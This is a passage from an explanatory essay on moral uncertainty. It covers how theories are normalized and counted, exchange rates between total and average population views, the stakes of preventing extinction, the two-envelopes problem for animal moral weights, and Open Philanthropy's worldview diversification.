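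They therefore favour her fundamental priors, which are her credences before she takes any evidence into account. These don't change as she learns, but two people with the same theories and the same current credences could get opposite verdicts because their priors differ. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on priors she had in the past. He also cites the economist Marcus Pivato, who considers the measure an ad hoc addition to the theory.

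Few people know their fundamental priors, let alone how an option compares with every option they might ever have faced. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord admit that this makes broad methods much harder to use. They reply that they are proposing a criterion of rightness, which determines which choice is correct. The decision procedure people should use to find that choice is a separate question.

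*Moral Uncertainty* instead tentatively prefers narrow methods, although MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both works. One reason is that an agent can at least roughly list the options in front of her. A criterion that nobody can apply may still be correct, but Sophie couldn't use it to decide what to say to the murderer.

### How many theories?

An agent must also decide what counts as one theory. Under My Favourite Theory, dividing utilitarianism into ten variants could split its credence and let egoism win. Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed treating two theories as versions of the same one only if the agent is certain that she will never face a choice on which they differ.

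MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who is 98% confident in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so her credence is spread over 98 versions at 1% each. These versions agree about her present choice but differ in a few rare cases, so they count as separate theories under the rule. Utilitarianism has the remaining 2%, more than any single version of prioritarianism, so she must follow it even though she is 98% sure that doing so is wrong.

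Gustafsson answers that if the versions of prioritarianism clearly belong together, there must be a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. If they don't, he says, the objection assumes that one should do what is most likely to be right, and that rule leads to cycles. But he doesn't say what the non-arbitrary way of grouping theories would be.

Splitting a theory into identical copies makes no difference to MEC, the Borda rule or the statistical methods, since the copies' credences add up to the original's. Merging theories that disagree can make a large difference. Suppose theory 1 has credence 4/9 and scores A at 20, B at 10 and C at 0. A rival outlook has credence 5/9, split between two versions. One has credence 2/9 and the same scores as theory 1, and the other has credence 3/9 and those scores reversed. If the agent normalizes all three separately,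 A wins, with 13.3 to C's 6.7.

If she first averages the two versions into one theory, that theory scores A at 8, B at 10 and C at 12. The two versions nearly cancel out, but normalization stretches the slight remaining preference for C until its spread matches theory 1's. C then beats A by 11.1 to 8.9. If she becomes certain that the version favouring A is false, and raises her other credences in proportion, theory 1's credence rises to 4/7. A then wins again, even though she has lost confidence in a view that ranks A first.

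MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by placing comparable theories on a common scale and normalizing the whole set together, without averaging them first. They credit Christian Tarsney with a harder case, where the numbers are the same but the two "versions" are one moral theory under two possible states of the facts. They tentatively suggest treating each combination of theory and facts separately here too. The drawback is that the agent then averages over the facts even if she believes a moral theory that rejects averaging, such as the view that people should always choose the option with the least bad worst outcome.

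## Why do choices about population size depend so heavily on the exchange rate?

Two theories can agree about how to treat the people who exist and still disagree about whether there should be more people. This disagreement affects small decisions, such as whether to have a child, and large ones, such as how much to spend on preventing human extinction. Because the stakes grow with every person added on some theories but level off or shrink on others, the number of people involved can affect MEC's verdict more than the agent's credences do.

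*Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) expresses the main views as formulas, where n is the number of people who ever live and w is their average lifetime well-being.

| View | Value of a world |
|---|---|
| Total | w × n |
| Average | w |
| Variable value | w × g(n), where g rises with n towards a ceiling |
| Critical-level | (w − α) × n, where α is a fixed level of well-being |
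| Presentist | Total well-being of past and present people |
| Necessitarian | Total well-being of those who will exist whatever the agent does |

The last two are person-affecting views, which try to capture the philosopher Jan Narveson's idea that making people happy is morally good but creating happy people is morally neutral.

All of these views have implications that are hard to accept. Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that the total view leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any world of very happy people, there is a better one in which a much larger population has lives barely worth living. A critical-level view with α well above zero avoids this, but it implies that adding a person whose life is worth living but below α makes the world worse. On the average view, it is better to add one person in agony to a happy world than billions who are only moderately happy. According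 to *Population axiology* (Greaves 2017), impossibility theorems show that no view can satisfy every requirement on certain lists of plausible ones, so choosing a view seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up. Someone who has followed this debate therefore has good reason to spread her credence across several views.

### Matching the total and average views

Suppose 8 billion people each have a well-being of 10, and a policy would add 8 billion more people with a well-being of 2 each. Total well-being would rise from 80 billion to 96 billion, a gain of 16 billion. Average well-being would fall from 10 to 6, a loss of 4. The agent has credence 0.1 in the total view and 0.9 in the average view.

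Someone who is unsure whether to accept the total or the average view needs an exchange rate between units of total and average well-being. One way to get it is to pick a world of some size N and assume that raising everyone's well-being there by one unit is equally valuable on both views. Doing so raises the total by N and the average by 1, so one unit on the average view counts as N units on the total view.

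If the agent matches the views at a population of one, which may seem natural because the total and the average are then the same number, the case for adding the 8 billion people is 0.1 × 16 billion = 1.6 billion, and the case against is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. MEC then recommends adding them unless she is more than 99.999999975% sure of the average view. If she matches the views at 8 billion people instead, the case against becomes 28.8 billion and MEC recommends leaving the population as it is. With these credences, the recommendation changes when the views are matched at about 444 million people. If she matches them at 10^100 people, a credence of about 4 × 10^−91 in the average view is enough for MEC to recommend against adding anyone.

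Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use the one-person world and the world of 10^100 people to show how a match can be partisan. Real decisions about population involve billions of people, which is far more than one and far fewer than 10^100. Matching the total and average views at the one-person world therefore makes the stakes enormous on the total view and tiny on the average view in nearly every real case, while matching them at the larger world has the opposite effect.

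The number of people added matters too. Adding m people with a well-being of 2 raises the total by 2m and lowers the average by 8m / (8 billion + m). Weighted by credence, the case for adding them is 0.2m and the case against is 7.2 × N × m / (8 billion + m). The m cancels, so MEC favours the addition whenever the final population, 8 billion + m, is more than 36 times N. With the views matched at 8 billion people, the final population must exceed 288 billion, which means adding more than 280 billion people. A large enough addition is favoured because the average cannot fall by more than 8, while the total rises by 2 for each person added. With the views matched at 10^100 people, the final population would have to exceed 3.6 × 10^101, which no real choice will involve.

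Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, regards this as a serious problem for MEC. In his example, a policy quadruples a population of 6 billion and halves its average happiness. If the two views are matched at a population of one person, MEC requires the agent to follow the total view unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view, which he finds crazy. Multiplying the average view's scores by a large number only moves the point at which the total view outweighs it, and nothing in either view indicates where that point should be.

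Broome goes further and denies that there is any exchange rate. In a passage from *Climate Matters* (2012) that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord quote, he argues that the value of a change in population has different units under different theories, and that these units may be incomparable. Value is measured in well-being on the total view and in well-being per person on the average view. Broome thinks averaging the two would be like averaging a distance and a speed.

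An exchange rate is still possible despite the mismatch of units. Just as a speed becomes a distance once someone specifies a length of time, an average becomes a total once someone specifies a number of people, N. But any exchange rate then requires a choice of N, and Broome can fairly reply that neither theory supplies one.

An agent who is unsure of N might divide her credence among several values. MacAskill finds it somewhat plausible that she should, and that the value with the higher stakes will then largely determine the verdict, though he worries about fanaticism if her credence in that value is very small. But which value has the higher stakes depends on which view supplies the fixed unit, as in the case of the near-absolutist and the lie. Suppose she is 50% confident that N is 1 and 50% confident that it is 10^100. If she keeps the total view's unit fixed, a unit on the average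 view is worth 5 × 10^99 in expectation, and the average view determines the verdict. If she keeps the average view's unit fixed, a unit on the total view is worth 0.5 in expectation, which is equivalent to an N of 2, and the total view determines the verdict.

### What happens as the numbers grow

Greaves and Ord accept that the exchange rate is disputed and ask what MEC recommends whatever the rate is. They consider only how good outcomes are, which leaves open whether people must always bring about the best one. They also assume that every view assigns numerical values, can compare any two outcomes without cycles, and evaluates an outcome the same way whether or not it actually comes about. The agent must have some credence in the total view, and her exchange rates must not change with population size.

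The simplest case adds one person whose life is worth living but below average. On the total view, this is an improvement equal to the person's well-being, whatever the population size. On the average view it is a loss, but the loss shrinks towards zero as the existing population grows, because one more person hardly affects the average of a very large group. The loss also shrinks towards zero on variable value views, and on person-affecting views the addition is neutral. So for any fixed exchange rates between the views, and any credence in the total view above zero, there is a population size beyond which MEC favours adding the person.

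Variable value views arose from the intuition, shared by Thomas Hurka and others, that adding people with below-average lives tends to improve a small population and make a large one worse. An agent who splits her credence between the total and average views and follows MEC will tend to reach the opposite verdicts, siding with the total view when the population is large.

Greaves and Ord's other two cases are a risk of extinction and the settlement of other planets. In both, the stakes on the total view grow without limit as the possible future population grows, while the strength of the rival views' opposition is bounded. To keep offsetting the total view, a rival view would have to favor the risk of extinction by an amount that grew without limit as the number of lives at risk increased. A view that reversed the total view's values would do this, but nobody holds such a view.

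Critical-level views are a more serious exception because their stakes also grow with each added person. If several of them share a unit, MEC treats them as one view whose critical level is the credence-weighted average of theirs. Greaves and Ord give the example of 40% credence in the total view, whose critical level is zero, and 10% in a view with critical level α. Together these act like 50% credence in a view with critical level α/5.

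If the agent has some credence in critical-level views, even the verdict on adding very large populations can depend on the exchange rate, because the rate affects the combined level. Suppose the agent has 4% credence in the total view and 6% in a view with a critical level of 5. At an exchange rate of 1, the combined level is 3, so adding people with a well-being of 2 looks worse as their number rises. That rate is reasonable if both views attach the same value to making an existing person happier. But if a unit on the critical-level view counted as less than about 0.44 of a unit on the total view, the combined level would fall below 2, and large numbers would favour adding the people.

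Greaves and Ord's result is that, for any fixed exchange rate, the total view prevails once the population is large enough. Real choices involve particular populations, and for any given population there is a rate at which the total view does not prevail. The result therefore cannot settle these choices without some limit on the rate.

The number of other people also matters. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call the total view additive because each life contributes its own value to a sum. The average view isn't additive, but they show that it and many other non-additive views converge with additive ones under certain circumstances. The arithmetic of averages shows how this can happen. If B people have an average well-being of b, adding m people at level w changes the average by m × (w − b) / (B + m). When m is small compared with B, this is roughly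 m × (w − b) / B, so adding twice as many people makes about twice the difference. The average view then behaves like a critical-level view with b as its critical level, and adding more people raises the stakes on the total and average views in about the same proportion.

### What equalizing the scales does

Greaves and Ord's result requires the exchange rate to stay the same as the population grows, and narrow normalization violates this requirement. With two options, narrow normalization reduces the choice to a majority vote, so a total view with 10% credence loses to an average view with 90%, whether the policy adds 8 billion people or 8 trillion.

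Broad normalization fixes the exchange rate, but the rate depends on which populations the agent includes. Greaves and Ord report that the total view can still overpower its rivals on some versions of this approach, though they omit the calculations, which they describe as messy.

Suppose the agent measures each view's range across worlds of up to M people, with average well-being anywhere from −10 to 10. The range is 20M on the total view and 20 on the average view, so equalizing the ranges amounts to matching the views at M, the largest population considered. In the earlier example, the final population had to exceed 36 times N for the total view to win with 10% credence. No world has more than M people, so the total view can never win at that credence. Even if the new people brought the population up to M, the total view would need more than 80% credence to win.

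With variance normalization, the probabilities of large worlds matter too. If average well-being has a mean of zero across the options and is independent of population size, equalizing the variances matches the views at the root mean square of the population, the square root of the average of n². Suppose most options involve 8 billion people and one in a hundred involves 8 trillion. The views then match at about 800 billion, and the total view wins only if the final population exceeds about 29 trillion, so it loses even in the largest world. If only one option in a million involves 8 trillion people, the views match at about 11 billion, and the total view wins once the final population passes roughly 410 billion. The agent has the same credences and faces the same choice in both cases, so the difference comes only from her estimate of how often very large populations are at stake.

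The motive for such methods is what Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call the principle of equal say, that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over an agent's decisions. They also state the objection that fairness is owed to people, not to theories. If a choice is unimportant on the average view, an accurate comparison should presumably reflect that. The objection has force if there is a true exchange rate, which Broome denies.

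### Repugnance and fanaticism

If large enough populations can make the total view prevail when an agent has almost no credence in it, MEC seems to imply the Repugnant Conclusion even for people who reject it. Greaves and Ord argue that it very nearly does. Because of critical-level views, the huge population that MEC ranks above a world of very happy people may need lives slightly above the combined critical level, rather than lives barely worth living. This difference is very small if the agent's combined level is close to zero.

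They offer a partial defence. On most views that rank the happy world higher, it is only modestly better, while on the total view a large enough rival is enormously better. It could therefore make sense to choose the larger world under uncertainty even if it is in fact worse. They expect many people to remain unconvinced, and add that no structural normalization can help, since the Repugnant Conclusion has always concerned populations of unlimited size. They are right about any fixed exchange rate. A narrow method does avoid the conclusion in a choice between two worlds if most of the agent's credence is in views that rank the happy one higher, but only by ignoring the stakes.

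The charge of fanaticism also applies to the more practical cases. Greaves and Ord agree that MEC can go wrong when tiny credences are combined with enormous stakes. A minuscule credence that it is wonderful to set cats on fire shouldn't govern anyone's life, and nobody should hand their wallet to a mugger who promises to use secret powers to deliver an arbitrarily large reward. But people sensibly insure their homes even though the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%. In their view, preventing extinction is more like insurance, because an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the total or critical-level views. They think the Repugnant Conclusion is closer to the mugging, since it follows from any credence above zero. They think it may call for a limited change to MEC in extreme cases.

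The comparison with insurance also requires a common unit of value. A homeowner can measure both the premium and the house in money, but the stakes on the total view look large enough to justify a "premium" only after someone has chosen an exchange rate between moral theories. A critic can therefore accept the 1% credence and still dispute the conclusion.

### The value of preventing extinction

Greaves and Ord estimate the effect for an agent who divides their credence between the total view and a person-affecting view. They suppose that humanity will last another million years on average, with 7 billion new people per century. They also suppose that the present generation can reduce the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being.

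The expected future contains 70 trillion lives, so the reduction in risk is worth 700 million lives. The sacrifice costs the equivalent of 7 million. This is a net gain of 693 million lives on the total view and a net loss of 7 million on the person-affecting view. If improving an existing person's life counts equally on both views, the stakes are 99 times as large on the total view, and a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to justify the sacrifice. If the same sacrifice reduced the risk by only one in a million, the ratio would be 9 and the required credence would be 10%.

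Their illustrative figures for settling other planets make the stakes 100 million times as large on the total view. The ratio is still about 50 even with ten colonies that last a thousand years each.

The total and person-affecting views both count the same benefits to the same living people, so this exchange rate between them is more defensible than any rate between the total and average views. But the recommendation still depends on the rate. With 10% credence in the total view, it reverses if a unit on that view counts as less than one eleventh of a unit on the person-affecting view. It also reverses under narrow normalization, which would require more than 50% credence in the total view to keep the original recommendation.

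The average view's position on extinction is less clear. Broome observed in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992) that the chance of extinction might be the dominant consideration on the total view but negligible on at least some versions of the average view. Greaves and Ord point out, however, that the average view can also give a reason to favour survival. Because living standards have risen over the centuries, future generations will raise the average across all of history if they live at least as well as people do now.

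In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, Broome (2013) expects that the likely course of climate change will kill tens of millions of people. A catastrophe that killed billions, with a probability of one in a hundred, would also kill tens of millions in expectation, so the deaths alone don't make it the dominant concern. But extinction within the next few thousand years would prevent at least tens of trillions of people from existing, which at the same probability is an expected loss of hundreds of billions of lives. How bad that loss is depends on population ethics. Most people feel that adding people to the world is neutral, and Broome argues that anyone who shares this intuition but thinks extinction would be terrible needs to explain how the two views fit together. An agent with 1% credence that preventing a life is as bad as ending one would, if the theories' units are treated as equal, still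 give the missing generations about a hundred times the weight of the expected deaths.

One way to resist such large numbers is to hold that value is bounded, so that past some point additional good lives add almost no value. This helps someone who is certain that value is bounded, but not someone who keeps some credence in the total view. At a fixed exchange rate, the total view still dominates when the population is large enough, because its stakes keep growing after the bounded view's level off. The total view outweighs variable value views for the same reason, since they already have such a ceiling.

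In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series from the research organization Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) add that a bound on the value of the whole universe would make little practical difference. If the universe is vast and contains many other civilizations, humanity can change its total value only slightly, and any smooth value curve is nearly a straight line over such a small range. For value to level off within the range humanity can affect, a theory has to bound the difference that humanity makes.

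Moorhouse and MacAskill also test how much normalization matters here. They compare three utilitarian views, giving each equal credence and scoring extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. "Common-sense utopia" is a very good society confined to our solar system.

| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
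| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. If the gap between extinction and the best future counts equally on all three views, the scores in the table already share a scale. The safety-focused option then has an expected value of 0.53. The upside-focused option has an expected value of −333 because the worst future scores so low on the third view.

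Moorhouse and MacAskill also match the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above plausibly agree about how bad the worst future is, because both count bad things without limit. The two bounded views plausibly agree about good futures. With the table's figures, this matching multiplies every score on the unbounded view by 10,000, and the upside-focused option now wins by about 1,667 to 167. When they equalize the variances, using their own assumptions about the distribution of outcomes, the safety-focused option wins only narrowly.

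They reject the method that fixes the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future, because it makes an agent's moral scale depend on cosmology. In about the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe within humanity's potential reach was over a billion times larger than previously thought. On the unbounded view, the best feasible future became proportionally more valuable. Keeping its value at 1 would have cut that view's weight in any decision about a fixed number of people to less than a billionth of what it had been. They argue that it would be absurd for a theory on which scale matters without limit to lose nearly all its influence because the universe turned out to be bigger. They tentatively conclude that unbounded views should have more influence than bounded ones when every option is better than extinction.

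## Can counting in human or animal units reverse a charity recommendation?

Suppose a donor can help either ten chickens or one person, and each individual helped would gain one unit of welfare. The donor is unsure about moral weights, which express how much one species' welfare counts relative to another's. She has 50% credence that a unit of chicken welfare counts as much as a unit of human welfare, and 50% credence that it counts a hundredth as much.

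If she counts in human units, each chicken's gain is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505. If she counts in chicken units, the person's gain is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5.

| Fixed unit | Ten chickens | One person | MEC recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 5.05 | 1 | Chickens |
| Chicken welfare | 10 | 50.5 | Person |

The recommendation reverses because the expected chicken-to-human value ratio is not the inverse of the expected human-to-chicken ratio. With the human unit fixed, a chicken's gain is worth 0.505 of a person's. With the chicken unit fixed, it is worth 1/50.5, or about 0.02, 25.5 times less. Whenever the ratio is uncertain, each species looks more valuable when the other is the unit. The verdict depends on the unit for 2 to 50 chickens, while both calculations favour the person over a single chicken and favour 51 or more chickens over the person.

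This is another case of choosing an exchange rate. Helping the chickens is better by 9 human units on the equal-weight theory, and helping the person is better by 0.9 on the theory that gives chickens a hundredth of the weight. Helping the chickens is therefore the better choice overall if one human unit on the hundredth-weight theory is worth fewer than 10 on the equal-weight theory. Fixing the human unit sets this rate at 1, which favors the chickens, and fixing the chicken unit sets it at 100, which favors the person.

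### From envelopes to elephants

The name "two-envelopes problem" comes from a puzzle about money. You hold one of two envelopes, and one contains twice as much as the other, but you don't know which. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain half or twice as much as yours, which averages to 1.25 times as much, so it seems you should switch. But after switching, the same argument would favor switching back. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, you gain $10 by switching if you hold the smaller amount and lose $10 if you hold the larger, so on average you gain nothing. The mistake is to calculate the average using "the amount in my envelope" as a single unit, when it could be either of two amounts.

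Brian Tomasik applied the puzzle to animals in *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, on his website Reducing Suffering. He credits DanielLC with noticing in 2009 that arguments for caring about small brains also work in reverse, and Carl Shulman with suggesting the comparison to envelopes in 2013. In his example, someone can spare either two elephants or one human from pain. She is evenly split between counting each elephant as much as the human and counting it a quarter as much because it supposedly has fewer neurons. In human units, helping the elephants has 1.25 times the expected value of helping the human. In elephant units, helping the human has 1.25 times the expected value of helping the elephants.

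Holden Karnofsky raised this problem in 2018 when discussing how the foundation Open Philanthropy should divide its money. His example, quoted in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (St. Jules, 2024), compares two views. On an animal-inclusive view, improving a chicken's life is worth at least 1% as much as improving a person's, and on a human-centric view it is worth nothing. In human units, 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view gives a chicken at least 0.1% of a person's weight, which is enough to send a great deal of money to animals. In chicken units, a person is worth up to 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view, so 10% credence in the human-centric view is enough to decide in favor of people. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but was troubled by the lack of a clear principle for choosing it.

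### Uncertainty about feelings and uncertainty about their value

The donor's 50% credences could mean that she is certain equally intense feelings matter equally, but unsure how much a chicken feels. They could also mean that she knows exactly what a chicken feels, but is unsure how much those feelings matter.

Tomasik argues that the paradox has a solution when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose scientists can measure intensity of feeling, have measured the person's gain at 1, and think each chicken's gain is equally likely to be 1 or 0.01. The expected total is then 5.05 for the chickens and 1 for the person, so the donor should help the chickens. The figure of 50.5 is a mistake because it averages chicken units of different sizes. The unit is a hundred times smaller when the person's gain is worth 100 units than when it is worth 1.

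But factual uncertainty doesn't always favour the human unit. If the scientists had measured the chicken at 1 and were unsure whether the person was at 1 or 100, the chicken unit would be the right one. In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, Shiller (2024) makes this point with two charities, one fighting tuberculosis and one removing lead. An oracle reveals that the tuberculosis charity is either ten times as good as the lead charity or half as good, with equal probability. If the tuberculosis charity's value is known to be 1, the lead charity is worth 1.05 on average and wins narrowly. If the lead charity's value is known to be 1, the tuberculosis charity is worth 5.25 on average and wins easily. A donor needs probabilities for the absolute amounts of good, because probabilities for the ratio alone don't determine which charity has the higher expected value.

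When the uncertainty is moral, better measurements cannot supply those absolute amounts. Tomasik describes a man called Jim, who lives happily until he dies of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian and a negative utilitarian, who gives suffering extra weight, agree about what Jim felt. The traditional utilitarian thinks his happiness outweighs his suffering by ten to one, and the negative utilitarian thinks the reverse. If we set the happiness at 10 on both views, the suffering is worth −1 on the traditional view and −100 on the negative one. With equal credence in each view, Jim's life has an expected value of −40.5. If we instead set the suffering at −1 on both views, the happiness is worth 10 on the traditional view and 0.1 on the negative one, and his life has an expected value of 4.05.

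Tomasik concludes that the moral version has no solution because each theory's scale is arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues deny that the scales are arbitrary, but they would still need evidence for a particular multiplier.

### The case for the human unit

St. Jules argues that most uncertainty about animals' moral weights is factual, and that the human unit should be held fixed. People value their own experiences directly, before they have any theory of what produces them. Learning that the human brain has 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion doesn't make a burn hurt less. Rival theories of pain are different explanations of the same human experience, so its badness should stay the same whichever theory is true, and only the estimate for chickens should vary. He compares this to learning that ice is water, which means there is more water than we thought but doesn't change what a glass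 of water is worth.

Fixing the chicken unit also fails if chickens might feel nothing. If they do feel nothing, a human is worth infinitely many chicken units, so even a tiny probability of this makes the average infinite.

Human experience offers more than one possible unit, and the paradox can arise between them. For example, someone might think a certain pain is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as a certain frustrated preference. St. Jules accepts this difficulty. He would repeat the calculation for each human reference point and combine the results using a method that doesn't require an exchange rate, such as a moral parliament, in which delegates for each view negotiate.

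St. Jules expects the results to remain fairly favourable to animals. Suppose that, whatever strength a human's moral claim might have, a chicken is at least half as likely to have a claim at least a hundredth as strong. The chicken's expected weight is then at least 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 of the human's, whichever reference point one fixes. It would therefore be better for a grant to help more than 200 chickens than to help one person. But a Kantian who thinks only rational beings have moral claims can reject the assumption, and St. Jules leaves open how to compare such a view with Kantian views that include animals.

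In a harder objection, humans and intelligent aliens are both impartial and agree on the probabilities for how their suffering compares. If each species treats its own suffering as the fixed unit, humans will give priority to aliens and aliens will give priority to humans. St. Jules finds this no worse than other moral disagreements, because each species has direct evidence only about its own suffering.

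A commenter on St. Jules's essay described a case in which this reasoning leads to a bad outcome. Two aid workers think that bednets are equally likely to be twice as good or half as good as deworming. One studies bednets, the other studies deworming, and each becomes 10% more effective in their own field. Each now has a good idea of what their own intervention is worth, so they use it as the unit and calculate that the other is 1.25 times as good on average. They both switch and waste their expertise, although both would have wanted to rule this out in advance. The commenter proposes the standard solution to the two envelopes problem, which is to start with probabilities for the absolute amounts. A worker who finds that bednets are surprisingly good should then think it less likely that deworming is twice as good. St. Jules doubts that anyone could choose such starting probabilities for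 suffering without fixing a scale arbitrarily.

Another commenter questioned whether experience can set a common human unit across theories. Welfare might grow in proportion to the number of neurons on one theory and to the square of that number on another. The squared theory plausibly implies far more human welfare, and feeling a stubbed toe doesn't show otherwise, because either theory could fit a pain of any absolute size. On this view, the donor should help the person if the hundredth-weight theory implies more than ten times as much human welfare as the equal-weight theory. St. Jules replies that both theories are meant to explain the same stubbed toe.

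St. Jules's reply is convincing for rival explanations of a single pain, but less so for theories that disagree about how many conscious subjects a brain contains. A small credence in a theory on which that number grows exponentially with the number of neurons could give one whale more expected weight than all living humans. St. Jules calls this absurd and treats how to count such subjects as a moral question. More generally, he concedes that fixing the human unit can lead to fanaticism, since an animal's weight cannot fall below zero but has no obvious upper limit. He blames expected-value reasoning rather than the choice of unit, and suggests giving more credence to more risk-averse moral views.

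### Methods that avoid choosing a species

Replacing the ordinary average with the geometric mean removes the asymmetry. The geometric mean of 1 and 0.01 is 0.1, and the geometric mean of 1 and 100 is 10, so a person is worth ten chickens in either unit and the donor's choice is a tie. St. Jules objects that this no longer maximizes expected value. The method also fails if there is any chance that chickens have no welfare, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

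Range normalization also gives a tie, because with two options and equal credences it reduces to an evenly split vote. Tomasik tries a wider version on the elephants, measuring each theory's range from everyone being hurt to no one being hurt, and again gets a tie. He rejects the method as a general rule because it would probably recommend selfishness to anyone with substantial credence in egoism. Bringing one's own welfare closer to its maximum is much easier than doing the same for all the animals on Earth. He prefers a moral parliament whose factions bargain over how to spend the money.

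### What Rethink Priorities' estimates fix

Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* covers eleven farmed species, including pigs, chickens, salmon, shrimp and bees. A species' welfare range is the difference between the best and worst experiences its members can have, relative to the same difference for humans. The term is unrelated to range normalization.

The estimates combine evidence about brains and behaviour with several theories of what that evidence reveals about feeling. On every theory, a human has a value of 1 and nonexistence a value of 0, so the theories differ only in the numbers for other animals. Shiller defends this by arguing that people know by introspection how bad their own pain is, so learning the true ratio of human to chicken suffering shouldn't make anyone's migraine feel better or worse.

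Shiller also argues that the project largely avoids the moral version of the problem because it assumes one moral theory, hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, so its uncertainty is mostly about facts. This defence works only if there is a fact about how intensely a chicken feels, beyond the facts about its brain structure and behaviour. If there is no such fact, researchers are deciding how to classify the chicken's states, and Shiller accepts that this would undermine the idea of a welfare range.

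Hedonism may also be false. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on any plausible theory, so a different theory would probably change the estimated gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. But a donor who accepts the estimates could still think that equally intense pain matters less in a chicken than in a person, and if she is unsure how much less, the paradox returns.

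### Does the unit change real recommendations?

*Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* quotes Karnofsky's 2016 figures, by which campaigns against cages for hens do far more good per dollar than the best human charities. The campaigns spared over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, while a year of human life costs about $100. If hens and humans have equal moral weight, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar.

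The donor who is split 50–50 between giving chickens the same weight as humans and giving them a hundredth of it would favour the campaigns in either unit. The campaigns are 5,050 times as good as the human charities with the human unit fixed, and about 198 times as good with the chicken unit fixed. At Rethink Priorities' median estimate of 0.332 for chickens, they are 3,320 times as good. If a different theory of welfare cut that estimate tenfold, they would still be 332 times as good.

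A lower minimum weight can restore the reversal. If a chicken counted for a millionth of a person under the donor's less favourable theory, the campaigns would still be about 5,000 times as good in human units, but only about a fiftieth as good in chicken units.

The gap between the charities may also be much smaller than the 2016 figures suggest. Replying to the essay, Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, said the foundation's estimates for the next animal grant and the next human grant were within a factor of ten of each other, not a thousand. Changing the unit could reverse a comparison that close. With the donor's credences, it would turn a tenfold advantage for animals into an advantage of about 2.5 to 1 for people.

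Donors can check how sensitive a recommendation is by varying the moral weights. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* recommends this and gives the example of a donor valuing animal welfare twice as much. But doubling the weight is a mild test, since changing the unit can alter it by a factor of 25. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, describes a different response in *Worldview Diversification*. It doubts that moral frameworks share a scale, and divides its money among worldviews according to how credible it finds them.

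## Should a donor split a budget between worldviews?

The foundation began dividing its money this way when it was called Open Philanthropy, and its co-founder, Karnofsky, explained why in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). The paper defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. A worldview combines moral views with views about facts and methods, and the two can be hard to separate. Someone who would rather fund malaria nets than pandemic prevention may think that future people matter less than living ones, or she may distrust calculations about the far future.

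Karnofsky's practical argument for funding several worldviews is that returns diminish. In many small fields, he estimated, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good if spent on the best one and 1 unit if spent on any other. Dividing the budget evenly then does 14 units of good, while spending it all on the best worldview does only 10, twice what a tenth of the budget would do there. Spending it all on the best worldview does more good than dividing it evenly only if that worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

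This calculation adds together the good done according to different worldviews, and Karnofsky was unsure how much sense that makes. His ethical argument doesn't depend on that addition. He imagines people with different values agreeing on how to use money before any of them knows who will have it. They might agree that anyone who ends up with far more money than the others will fund everyone's causes up to the point of diminishing returns. With the same figures, the rich person would do half as much good by her own values, and the others would be far better off by theirs.

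Karnofsky did not recommend diversification to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. This makes sense if the reason to diversify is diminishing returns, because a small donor won't use up the good opportunities in any field. But if the reason is that the values cannot be compared, a small gift raises the same problem as a large one.

### Setting the shares

In Open Philanthropy's 2018 update, Karnofsky names three main worldviews. Under the long-termist worldview, a grant's value depends on its effect on civilization's long-run prospects. The other two are near-termist, one giving animals significant weight and the other counting only humans. Each worldview would get its own "bucket" of capital, with grants judged by that worldview's standard. Karnofsky thought equal buckets too crude and preferred to start from how plausible each worldview was, perhaps measured by the probability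 that one would endorse it after long reflection.

Other considerations would then change the shares. Suppose one worldview has 80% credence and another has 20%, but the second offers opportunities a thousand times as good if it is correct. Karnofsky saw an argument for giving the second more than 20% of the budget. He also wanted to reserve about 10% of the money for "straightforward charity", which helps people without relying on speculative reasoning, and at least $50 million a year each for policy and scientific research. He expected long-termist causes to receive more than half of the total.

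Adjusting for stakes brings back the need for an exchange rate between worldviews. To call one worldview's opportunities a thousand times as good as another's, a donor has to measure both in the same unit, and the lack of such a unit was one reason for having buckets. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this difficulty and expected to settle on a compromise.

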